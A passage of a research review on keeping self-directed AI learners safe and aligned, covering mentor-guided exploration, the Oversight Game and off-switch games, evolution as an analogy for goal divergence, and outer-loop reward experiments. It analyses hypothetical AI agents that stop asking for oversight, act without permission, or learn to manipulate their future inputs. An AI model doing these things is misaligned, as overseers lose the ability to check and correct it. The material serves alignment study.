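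The guarantees hold only if the mentor's actual policy is among those Mentee considers possible. Even then, Mentee isn't guaranteed to act optimally. For example, if the mentor never opens a certain drawer, Mentee may never find out that the best tool is inside. Mentee can do better than the mentor by making better use of what the mentor has shown it, but nothing ensures that it will.

A more serious weakness is that the second guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, compares values from whatever situation Mentee is already in. If Mentee has damaged itself so badly that the mentor could do no better from there, it still counts as matching the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Acting on a mistaken belief could still lead Mentee to disaster.

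They tested a simplified version in a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward 75% of the time. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor was a program that avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It let the mentor choose about 6.7% of its steps. The comparison with the other agents was uneven because only Mentee had a mentor that could avoid the traps. The test does show that, in a simple world, a mentor with no skill beyond avoiding disaster can be enough.

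Cohen and colleagues let the mentor choose actions, rather than veto the agent's, because a mentor might not recognise the danger in a sequence of actions the agent proposes. People avoid many dangerous sequences simply because they would never think of them. Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better when the mentor can reliably recognise risky actions, because it interferes less.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

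Other researchers have looked for guarantees that limit the damage an agent does while it learns. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first show that, in general, an agent must either question its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could always avoid one.

The agent can escape this dilemma if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and if what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The second condition means that if the agent is in situation *x* but takes the mentor's action for *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's action for *x* would give by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, for some constant *L*. Under both conditions, the rate at which the agent asks the mentor and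 its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, go to zero as the planned period of operation gets longer.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that also have to earn reward. It illustrates the problem with two actions that an agent cannot tell apart on its own, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The paper's standard compares the agent with a mentor run separately from the same start, so an agent that picks the wrong action keeps losing to the mentor at every later step, even if it then does as well as it still can.

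The algorithm compares each new situation with those in which it has already asked a mentor for help. If it finds a close enough match for the action it is about to take, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. It also occasionally asks at random, to keep learning. Over *T* steps, the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward each grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

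Because that exponent is below 1, the share of steps on which the agent asks tends to zero, but perhaps extremely slowly. If we ignore constant factors, an agent in a one-dimensional world would ask on about 3% of its first million steps. In ten dimensions it would ask on 53% of them, and the share would take around 10^44 steps to fall to 1%. Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial training data would reduce the number of questions considerably, but they say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an unsolved problem.

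In simpler worlds, an agent can aim to outperform its mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a guarantee for an agent that occasionally delegates an action to an adviser, in worlds with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent approaches the best possible reward if the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of picking the best one. The adviser must also be available whenever the agent asks. Only experiments with human guidance can test whether real people come close to meeting these conditions.

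### The Oversight Game

Designers wrote the rule for asking into all of these agents. An agent that instead decides according to its own reward may get more reward by not asking. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) look for conditions under which people would have no reason to object when the agent stops asking.

An existing AI system with fixed parameters proposes an action at each step. A control layer then decides whether to act or ask, and at the same time a human decides whether to trust or oversee.

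| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can approve it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to represent situations in which forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

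Their main theorem requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, each player's expected total reward splits into a part that both share and a part that the player's own choices cannot affect:

*V*(AI) = *Φ* + *U*(AI)

*V*(human) = *Φ* + *U*(human)

*Φ* depends on both players' choices, while *U*(AI) depends only on the human's and *U*(human) only on the AI's. The theorem also needs an *ask-burden* condition: *U*(human) does not fall when the AI switches from asking to acting, so people get no separate benefit from being asked.

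Suppose the AI makes this switch in one situation while the human's behaviour stays the same, and the AI gains 2. *U*(AI) has not changed, so the whole gain comes from *Φ*, and the human gains 2 as well. If being asked was a nuisance that lowered the human's payoff by 0.5, the human gains 2.5 in total. So when the ask-burden condition holds, a gain in autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human. But if being asked was worth 3 to the human, perhaps because it kept them informed about what the system was doing, the condition fails and the human loses 1.

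### How often the conditions would hold

Overman and Bayati do not expect the conditions to arise naturally, and treat them as specifications for designers to meet. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward. The theorem then holds trivially, since anything that benefits one player benefits the other. But making an AI system pursue exactly what people want is the problem that oversight was supposed to help with.

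In their own version, the shared reward consists of penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. They prove that if any safe ways of playing exist, one of them uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the penalties further without giving up safety. For this to work, people must be able to say which actions are unsafe in every situation. That may be feasible for a smart lock, but much less so for a learner that keeps finding new situations.

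They also describe a version with different rewards, in which the human can intervene only by shutting the AI down. They assume that the human values the outcome of each proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. This excludes the case people worry about most, where the AI values an outcome more than the human does. Suppose an action gives the AI a reward of 4 and the human −6, shutdown gives both 0, being asked lowers the human's reward by 1, and the human oversees half the time. If the AI acts without asking, its expected reward rises from 2 to 4, while the human's falls from −4 to −6.

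If the human's and the AI's rewards are not identical but each differs from a common reward by at most *κ* per step, the human loses at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the AI makes a switch that benefits the AI. Here *γ* is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With *γ* at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100. A *κ* of 0.01 limits the human's loss to 4, but a *κ* of 0.25 gives a limit of 100, which the loss could never exceed anyway.

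In the experiments, both players received the shared reward. In a grid where lava was added after the original system had been trained, violations fell from about 15% to zero, with intervention on about 28% of steps. In simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. A language model played the human, and the researchers had built the risks and penalties into each task. The results show that two learners can coordinate when the incentives are right, but not how a tired or distracted person would play.

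Even a perfectly shared reward does not guarantee that people stay in control. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant and a rational human who want the same thing but know different things. In the paper's example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

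| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. Both do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. But in one case out of four, the assistant then runs code on a system where it will fail, and the human has no chance to stop it. By the definitions used here, this assistant is fully aligned but less controllable than one that always waits. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

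For self-directed learners, the most important restriction in the Oversight Game is that the system proposing the actions never changes. The control layer learns when that system needs checking. If the system kept training on inputs it chose, it would make mistakes in different situations, and the control layer would keep requesting checks in the old ones until somebody retrained it.

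## What natural evolution shows about selecting for a goal

Animals choose much of what they learn from, as when a young crow picks which objects to pull apart. Natural selection shaped the brains that make these choices, so it is a real example of an outer loop that has produced self-directed learners. Selection has no intentions, but it has a simple criterion. Genes become more common when the animals that carry them leave more surviving offspring or help their relatives do so. Biologists call success by this criterion inclusive genetic fitness.

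Animals eat because they are hungry, and they play, explore and seek sex because they have drives to do so, not because they are pursuing fitness itself. Each drive is a proxy for fitness that usually led to more offspring in the environment where it evolved. Dupoux and colleagues warn that such proxies can also lead animals into addiction or self-harm. They call this "alignment hacking" and think that artificial agents with similar internal signals may have the same weakness.

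### Why selection produces drives

A drive has to respond to something an animal can detect, such as sugar, and no animal can detect how many grandchildren it will have. Selection also depends only on what animals do in the surroundings they live in, so it cannot separate two drives that lead to the same behaviour there.

Suppose some people desire sex and others desire children. Without contraception, people in both groups raise four children on average, and neither group becomes more common. With contraception, people in the first group might raise one child each, while those in the second still raise four. The two desires always differed, but no earlier generation faced a situation that would have revealed the difference.

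Selection can eventually correct such a divergence, but it may take a long time. If a fully inherited desire gave people 10% more surviving children, it would take about 48 generations to spread from 1% of the population to half, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation.

### Contraception, overeating and addiction

Since 1950, the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from almost 5 to 2.2, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews several evolutionary explanations. One is that human psychology evolved to strive for sex and status, not for a particular family size, and that contraceptives have now separated sex from reproduction. Colleran notes that theorists have done almost no work on this explanation. Other explanations are that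 parents in market economies may have fewer children to invest more in each, or that people may copy successful individuals who gave up having children to keep their position.

Colleran found no evidence that small families make up for having fewer children by having more descendants in later generations, contrary to what some researchers have suggested. If they did, low fertility would not be a divergence from fitness. The divergence is therefore well supported, but the role of contraception in causing it is less certain. People also want children for their own sake. In a United Nations survey of 14,000 people, reported in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, most considered two or three children ideal, and nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted.

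Researchers can test the effect of changed surroundings directly with food. *The evolution of personality disorders* gives the usual account, that a craving for fat and carbohydrates once led people to game and fruit and now leads them to fast food. In one trial, 20 adults lived in a research unit and ate as much as they liked for two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on unprocessed food. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that they ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, and lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. A longer trial of 55 people, described in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026), found a smaller gap. Participants lost weight on both diets, about 1% on processed food and 2% on minimally processed food.

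However, the usual account may identify the wrong drive. Participants in the first trial rated the two diets as equally pleasant, and *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* points instead to the food's calorie density and how fast people eat it. If so, people may overeat mainly because they feel full too late, rather than because they find the food irresistible. These trials also measured weight, not reproduction, so they show appetite diverging from health more directly than from reproductive fitness.

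Addiction is the most disputed case. Many neuroscientists argue that drugs "hijack" a reward system that evolved for food and sex. *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'* (2013) quotes a version in which addiction depends largely on recent inventions, such as the hypodermic needle and the corked bottle. However, *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (2008) points out that nicotine, morphine and cocaine are nerve poisons that plants evolved to stop animals eating them, so animals should have evolved to find them unpleasant. The 2013 paper proposes that people evolved to regulate their intake of these poisons, which would make some drug use an adaptation rather than a malfunction.

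### Animals that choose the wrong habitat

Other species also follow cues that have stopped working. Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Some roads and buildings reflect this light more strongly than streams do. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes insects laying eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die. Biologists call this an ecological trap.

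An animal that chooses a habitat also chooses much of its later experience, as does a learner that chooses its own training inputs. *Trapped by habitat choice* reports an evolutionary experiment and compares several ways of choosing. An inherited preference for one habitat can trap a population in a worse habitat, and this trap can be very stable. A preference for the habitat where an animal grew up can also trap a population, but less firmly, because a few animals end up in the better habitat by accident and their offspring then prefer it. Animals that choose according to how well they perform in each habitat should avoid the trap, unless they misjudge their performance.

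A self-directed learner could likewise choose inputs by their results instead of by a fixed feature such as novelty. Rewarding learning progress does this to some extent, but the reward doesn't depend on what the learner's owner wants it to learn.

The whole comparison looks like this:

| In nature | In a self-directed learner | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for surviving offspring | An outer loop that applies a fitness reward | People choose the reward and can change it |
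| Hunger, curiosity and sexual desire | Intrinsic rewards | People can write these directly or inspect them |
| Learning during an animal's life | The inner loop | People can interrupt it |
| A changed habitat | Inputs the learner has found or made for itself | People can restrict what it finds |

The last row fits humans better than insects, because people invented contraceptives, fast food and purified drugs, whereas insects did not build the roads that trap them. These human cases resemble auto-induced distributional shift.

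### Whether the divergence was a loss

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human intelligence enormously increased our species' reproductive success, which is what evolution selects for. He reasons that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out. Falling birth rates complicate this argument but don't refute it. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that the researchers Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. They still expect the population to reach about 9 billion around 2056 before it declines.

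Ecoffet and colleagues accept that humans diverged from what evolution selected for, but argue that much of the result was good. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. People then used it to work out where their desires came from, to question those desires, and to build institutions that serve other ends. A society that cared only about maximising reproduction would eliminate love, justice and creativity wherever they got in the way. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans going beyond the criterion that produced them. They therefore think designers may sometimes want AI agents to do the same.

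But people who judge this outcome to be good are using values that the divergence produced. Evolution has no interests that the change could have harmed, whereas people who build AI systems do have interests at stake. If an AI system came to reject its training incentives in favour of something it valued more, it might approve of the change, just as people approve of theirs, while its designers lost what they wanted.

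The change could still be good for people if the system's new values resembled human ones. Ecoffet and colleagues say this is more likely if some moral claims are objectively correct, a view called moral realism, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same conclusions. Philosophers still dispute moral realism. A reader commenting on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, an essay about the origin of human values, worried that many different sets of values might do equally well under conditions like those of human evolution, and that a world ideal by one set could be terrible by another.

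### Pope and Byrnes on whether evolution is evidence

Some AI safety researchers use human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow and its alignment fails to keep up. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the analogy provides no support for this prediction.

Pope begins with the speed of human progress. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. In most species, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Even if only a ten-thousandth survives, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Human abilities grew rapidly because culture removed this waste, and AI developers do not waste learning on that scale.

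Pope also denies that contraception shows a trained system misbehaving in a new setting. Nobody trained a human in the ancestral environment and then moved that human to the present. Each person learns from birth, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. To repeat evolution's result for the same reasons, he says, a developer would have to:

- build an inner learner whose reward makes no mention of human values;
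- give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer loop;
- let it run without supervision or intervention.

He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps.

Three years later, Dupoux and colleagues proposed a design closer to this than Pope thought any sane developer would build. Their outer loop would score each agent only at the end of its simulated lifetime, and they estimate that it would take millions of lifetimes, with the agent learning from millions of data points in each. Pope's objection is therefore strong for language models trained in the usual way but weaker for this kind of learner. The proposal still differs from evolution because designers would write the fitness reward and might also audit System M or intervene in it.

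His point about separate training runs also seems to apply less well to a system that never stops learning. Modern people have much the same drives as their ancestors but learn from different inputs, and they end up wanting different things. A self-directed learner could change in the same way within a single run if its intrinsic reward stayed fixed while it found new inputs. Pope considers AI systems that refine their own training data riskier than other routes to rapid progress, because feedback could lead them away from human-compatible values. He still expects the risk to be manageable, since training a model to act a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances.

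Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, and accepts it only as proof that certain things can happen. For a closer comparison, he imagines a designer called Ev, who writes the human drives herself, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and then leaves. When she returns today, she finds people playing video games indoors to satisfy their urge to explore, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She did not foresee these inventions, even though she knew every drive in detail.

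Byrnes focuses the comparison on open-ended autonomous learning. People generate ideas, keep those that seem to work and build on them, which gives them options that no earlier generation had. They correct many of their mistaken beliefs when something fails, such as a badly designed bridge falling down. Such failures do not correct goals in the same way, so abilities may carry over to new situations while alignment does not.

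The opposing argument is that people can usually judge an outcome long before they know how to bring it about. Someone who could never make a dangerous virus can still object to making one, and an AI system could learn that preference. Evolution also never supervised anyone. Byrnes agrees that supervision would make a considerable difference, but he doubts that people can stay involved at every step once systems can develop new ideas without them. Much of his disagreement with Pope is therefore about how much autonomy future systems will have, and evidence from evolution cannot settle that question.

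### What one uncontrolled case can establish

Human evolution shows that an outer loop can select for one goal over a very long time and still produce learners that pursue others. Selecting for a goal therefore does not guarantee learners that share it.

We can learn very little from evolution about how often designed systems would diverge from the goal they were selected for. Suppose we treat every rate of divergence from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then count evolution as one random trial in which divergence occurred. There is then a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 16% and 99%. Even this range overstates what we can learn, because evolution is not a random example of a designed system. The many known ecological traps do not give a rate either, because biologists look for animals that choose badly and nobody has a matching count of drives that kept working when the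 habitat changed.

Breeding is a closer comparison than natural evolution, because people choose what to select for. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. They also mention that cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and left the pest unaffected. The fox breeders selected again in every generation, but nobody could control the toads after their release. This fits the idea that continued control matters, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to prove it.

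To measure how often divergence occurs, researchers would have to run an outer loop many times with different rewards, surroundings and amounts of intervention. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest doing this on a computer by running an open-ended search for a while, splitting it into independent copies, and measuring how far the copies diverge.

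## Simulation experiments with fitness rewards

In a simulation, researchers can run an outer loop many times, change the fitness reward it applies and examine the learners it produces.

### Optimisation on two levels

Dupoux and colleagues describe control through an outer loop as two nested optimisation problems. Each learner starts from a set of numbers *φ*, which acts as its genes. In slightly simplified notation:

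- At birth: *A*(0), *B*(0), *M* = Init(*φ*)
- During life: *A*(*i* + 1), *B*(*i* + 1) = Update(*M*, *A*(*i*), *B*(*i*), environment)
- Across lifetimes: choose *φ* to minimise *L*(*A*(0) … *A*(*K*), *B*(0) … *B*(*K*))

Part *A* learns by observing, and part *B* learns by acting. *M* is the meta-controller, which stays fixed during life, and *K* is the number of updates in a lifetime. *L* measures how badly the whole life went, so minimising it amounts to maximising a fitness reward.

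People write only *L* and the environments. For a household robot, they might build thousands of simulated homes and score each robot on how well it ran one of them for a simulated year. The outer loop, rather than a person, would determine whether the robot is curious about latches or about people, by keeping whichever kind of curiosity went with higher scores.

The inner loop gets feedback at every step, but the outer loop gets only one score per lifetime, because *L* depends on everything that happened from birth to the last update. That score doesn't show which lessons helped, and it is affected by luck. Suppose scores for the same design vary between lifetimes with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a new design is 2 points better on average. Engineers would need about 200 lifetimes of each design before the difference reached twice its standard error. This is one reason the proposal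 would take millions of lifetimes. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable, so that *A*, *B* and *M* can evolve together.

A learner takes in a lot of information during its life, but little of it directly concerns fitness. *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution can turn some of this information into reward signals that the learner generates for itself. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that at least one such signal has to be inborn. If a learner had to learn how to judge its own behaviour, it would need another standard to guide that learning, and so on without end.

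### Evolving what a learner finds rewarding

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let evolution write the inborn standard. Their agents lived in a simulated world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. An evaluation network scored how good the agent's current situation was, and it never changed during the agent's life. An action network chose the agent's moves and learned from this reward:

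*r* = *E*(now) − *E*(one step ago)

Here *E* is the evaluation network's score. If a move raised *E*, the agent became more likely to repeat that move. No built-in reward marked food as good or carnivores as bad. Agents whose evaluation networks scored starvation highly tended to die before reproducing, so survival and reproduction served as a fitness reward.

Ackley and Littman compared these agents with others that only evolved, only learned, kept fixed random networks or moved at random. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, but the original paper reported no statistical tests and included too few details for others to repeat the experiment exactly. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each design 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

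| Design | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning again did best, but most of the advantage over random movement came from learning. Adding evolution to learning gained about 60 steps, or 6%, and evolution alone did slightly worse than random movement. With 100 runs per design instead of 4,000, the standard error of that 60-step difference would have been about 67 steps, so a small study could easily have missed it. Longer runs might show a larger benefit from evolution, since it needs many generations.

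Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the agents' neural networks with short lists of if-then rules. The rule-based agents survived 1,277 steps on average when they both learned and evolved. Rules are in principle easier to read than network weights, which would make it easier to check what an evolved learner finds rewarding.

According to Batali and Grundy, Ackley and Littman's agents had an advantage because their evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. In Batali and Grundy's own worlds, which had 16 states and four actions, the agents received only the number of the current state in binary. In one world, each action flipped one digit of that number. States with two 1s raised fitness and states with three or four 1s lowered it, but the agents had no direct information about this.

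Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations, but these also contained systematic distortions that often improved the agents' behaviour. Selection therefore does not always favour learners that judge their own fitness correctly.

Other distortions do harm. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherited a reward function with small mutations, learned from it throughout life, and had more offspring if they kept their energy up. Starting from random values, the populations evolved sensible rewards for eating. Rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. The strongly positive rewards could lead agents to waste energy while looking for food. Rewards for less important foods were also unstable. If this pattern is general, an outer loop will reliably set only the rewards that affect fitness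 most, and the others will vary by chance, including some that people might care about.

### Why the best reward differs from the fitness reward

An obvious way to avoid such distortions is to give the learner the fitness reward itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that this can make the learner perform worse. They defined the optimal reward for a given learner as:

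*r*\* = the *r* that maximises the average of *F*(*h*) over the environments

Here *h* is the learner's full history of adapting to one environment while pursuing reward *r*, and *F* is the fitness of that history. The definition doesn't require *r*\* to resemble *F*.

In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one environment to the next. Eating removed the agent's hunger for one step, and fitness was simply the number of steps without hunger. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step after drinking wore in. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the highest fitness:

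| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, mattered most. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one penalized thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size. When it was too large, the agent avoided thirst so persistently that it seldom ate.

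The penalty helped because the agent learned slowly. An agent rewarded only for food has to discover that drinking now makes eating possible several moves later. With unlimited time, its learning algorithm would discover this without the penalty. The penalty provides an immediate signal, though the agent still has to learn where the water is. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat this as a general design principle, separating the goals that designers give an agent from the goals they want it to achieve.

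A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The grid contained two boxes, and food was available only at the moment a closed box opened. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one made opening a box mildly attractive even without food. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and began eating efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness didn't start learning about the boxes until then.

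*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises fitness. A reward for eating is aligned in this sense, but the simplest rewards of this kind did very poorly in the grid with food and water. A designer who selects for results in a limited lifetime should therefore expect learners with other goals. For 10,000 steps, the agents in the second experiment opened boxes even though this earned no fitness. If the food had never arrived, they could not have learned from their inborn reward that opening boxes had become pointless.

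Each reward function had so few values that Singh and colleagues could test every candidate and read the winning ones to see what they encouraged. Neither would be possible if the reward were a large neural network.

### An outer loop that reveals a hidden incentive

In these experiments, the outer loop changed the learners' goals. Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can also change how learners achieve a fixed goal. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner's behaviour changes its later inputs.

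"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between incentives that exist and those that affect learning. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had, and *revealed* otherwise. For example, a news recommender's incentive to drive away unpredictable readers can stay hidden if training considers only the current prediction.

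Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out what reveals such incentives. In one, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers have a mean of zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of *σ*², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

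Predicting *c* for a random number with mean zero and variance *v* gives an expected squared error of *v* + *c*². The honest policy is to predict zero for both numbers, which costs:

*σ*² + 1

The manipulative policy is to predict zero for the first number and just above 0.5 for the second. Once it has taken effect, it costs about:

0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25

Manipulation therefore pays when 1 + *σ*² is greater than 1.25, which means when *σ*² exceeds 0.25. If *σ*² is 1, the errors are:

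| | First step | Each later step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 |
| Manipulative | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Manipulation raises the learner's error by 0.25 immediately and lowers it by 0.75 on every later step. Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error, so it pushes the second prediction back towards zero. Learners trained this way almost always passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still minimised the same loss. In large populations, many learners now predicted above 0.5.

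Random variation creates differences between learners that the outer loop can select. Each update moves a learner's second prediction towards the latest value of the second number, which is above 0.5 about 31% of the time. A learner that takes large steps will sometimes cross the threshold by accident. Its error then falls at the next step, and the outer loop may copy it before ordinary training corrects the prediction. Krueger and colleagues found that failure was more common with larger populations, which contain more of these learners, and with more frequent copying, which gives the outer loop more chances to copy them before they are corrected.

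### Learners that should ignore the future

Another unit test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous choice:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5. The designers wanted an agent that maximised only its current reward and so had no incentive to change its future inputs. The correct behaviour for such an agent was to defect.

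Agents without an outer loop defected as intended, but population-based training led many to cooperate. A different outer loop, which optimised the total reward over an interval, had the same effect when the interval was longer than one step. The effect therefore did not depend on copying successful learners. An outer loop that measures performance over a longer period can favour behaviour whose benefits come later, even when the inner loop does not optimise for them.

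Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Even without the outer loop, 10 of 30 runs settled on cooperating most of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action cooperates mainly after it has just cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it can wrongly credit those rewards to its current choice. The result required specially chosen starting conditions, without which the agent always learned to defect.

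### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between parallel copies of the environment. A learner acts in one copy, receives its reward and moves to the next copy before its action has any further effect, so another learner experiences those later effects.

In the prediction test with *σ*² equal to 1, if every learner manipulates, each has an error of 1.25, because the learner before it has already removed the variance of the first number. If one learner honestly predicts zero instead, its error at that step is only 1, and the restored variance adds to the next learner's error. The honest learner ranks higher, so the outer loop favours it, even though the population would have lower error if everyone manipulated (1.25) than if everyone were honest (2).

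In both unit tests, context swapping reduced manipulation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The exception was the prisoner's dilemma with only ten learners and copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, context swapping kept every run from settling on cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic. Users who liked what they saw came back more often, which changed the mix of users. The recommender was trained to predict which article a user would choose. Some versions also used population-based training, which selected among 20 learners for accuracy.

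The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience change faster and users' interests change faster and further. For a given level of accuracy, the outer loop reduced the change when accuracy was below 60% and increased it when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the incentive. The researchers had built the simulation so that some change was inevitable, and the pattern depended on the audience changing faster than individual interests.

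Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes caused by population-based training here, and it made recommenders without an outer loop learn less well. The copies started with identical users but diverged, so the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another. In the unit tests, by contrast, the same policy worked in every copy.

Context swapping would create a similar difficulty for a household robot. If engineers moved the robot to another simulated home after every action, it would have no incentive to rearrange a home for its own later convenience, but it also could not learn where anything was kept. Context swapping removes the link between an action and its later consequences for the same learner, which a system designed to adapt to its surroundings needs.

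### Intrinsic rewards from a language model

Using an outer loop to find an intrinsic reward takes a lot of computation. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead derived the reward from a language model that had already learned much about human preferences. They tested it in NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects.

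The game often describes events in short messages, such as a report that a door has opened. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages and chose the one it considered better for the player. Klissarov and colleagues trained a separate network to assign each message a score *r* that matched those choices:

*P*(first message preferred) = *e*^*r*(first) / (*e*^*r*(first) + *e*^*r*(second))

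The agent then received the score as an intrinsic reward whenever it saw a message. Low scores counted as zero. The reward shrank each time a message was repeated, so the agent could not keep getting rewarded indefinitely for one event.

With this reward alone, the agent scored higher than an agent trained directly on the game score. It also played more like a person. It stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and was less likely to kill its own pet. The agent trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon before it was strong enough to survive there.

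In another task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Klissarov and colleagues combined the two rewards:

*r*(total) = *α*₁ × *r*(intrinsic) + *α*₂ × *r*(task)

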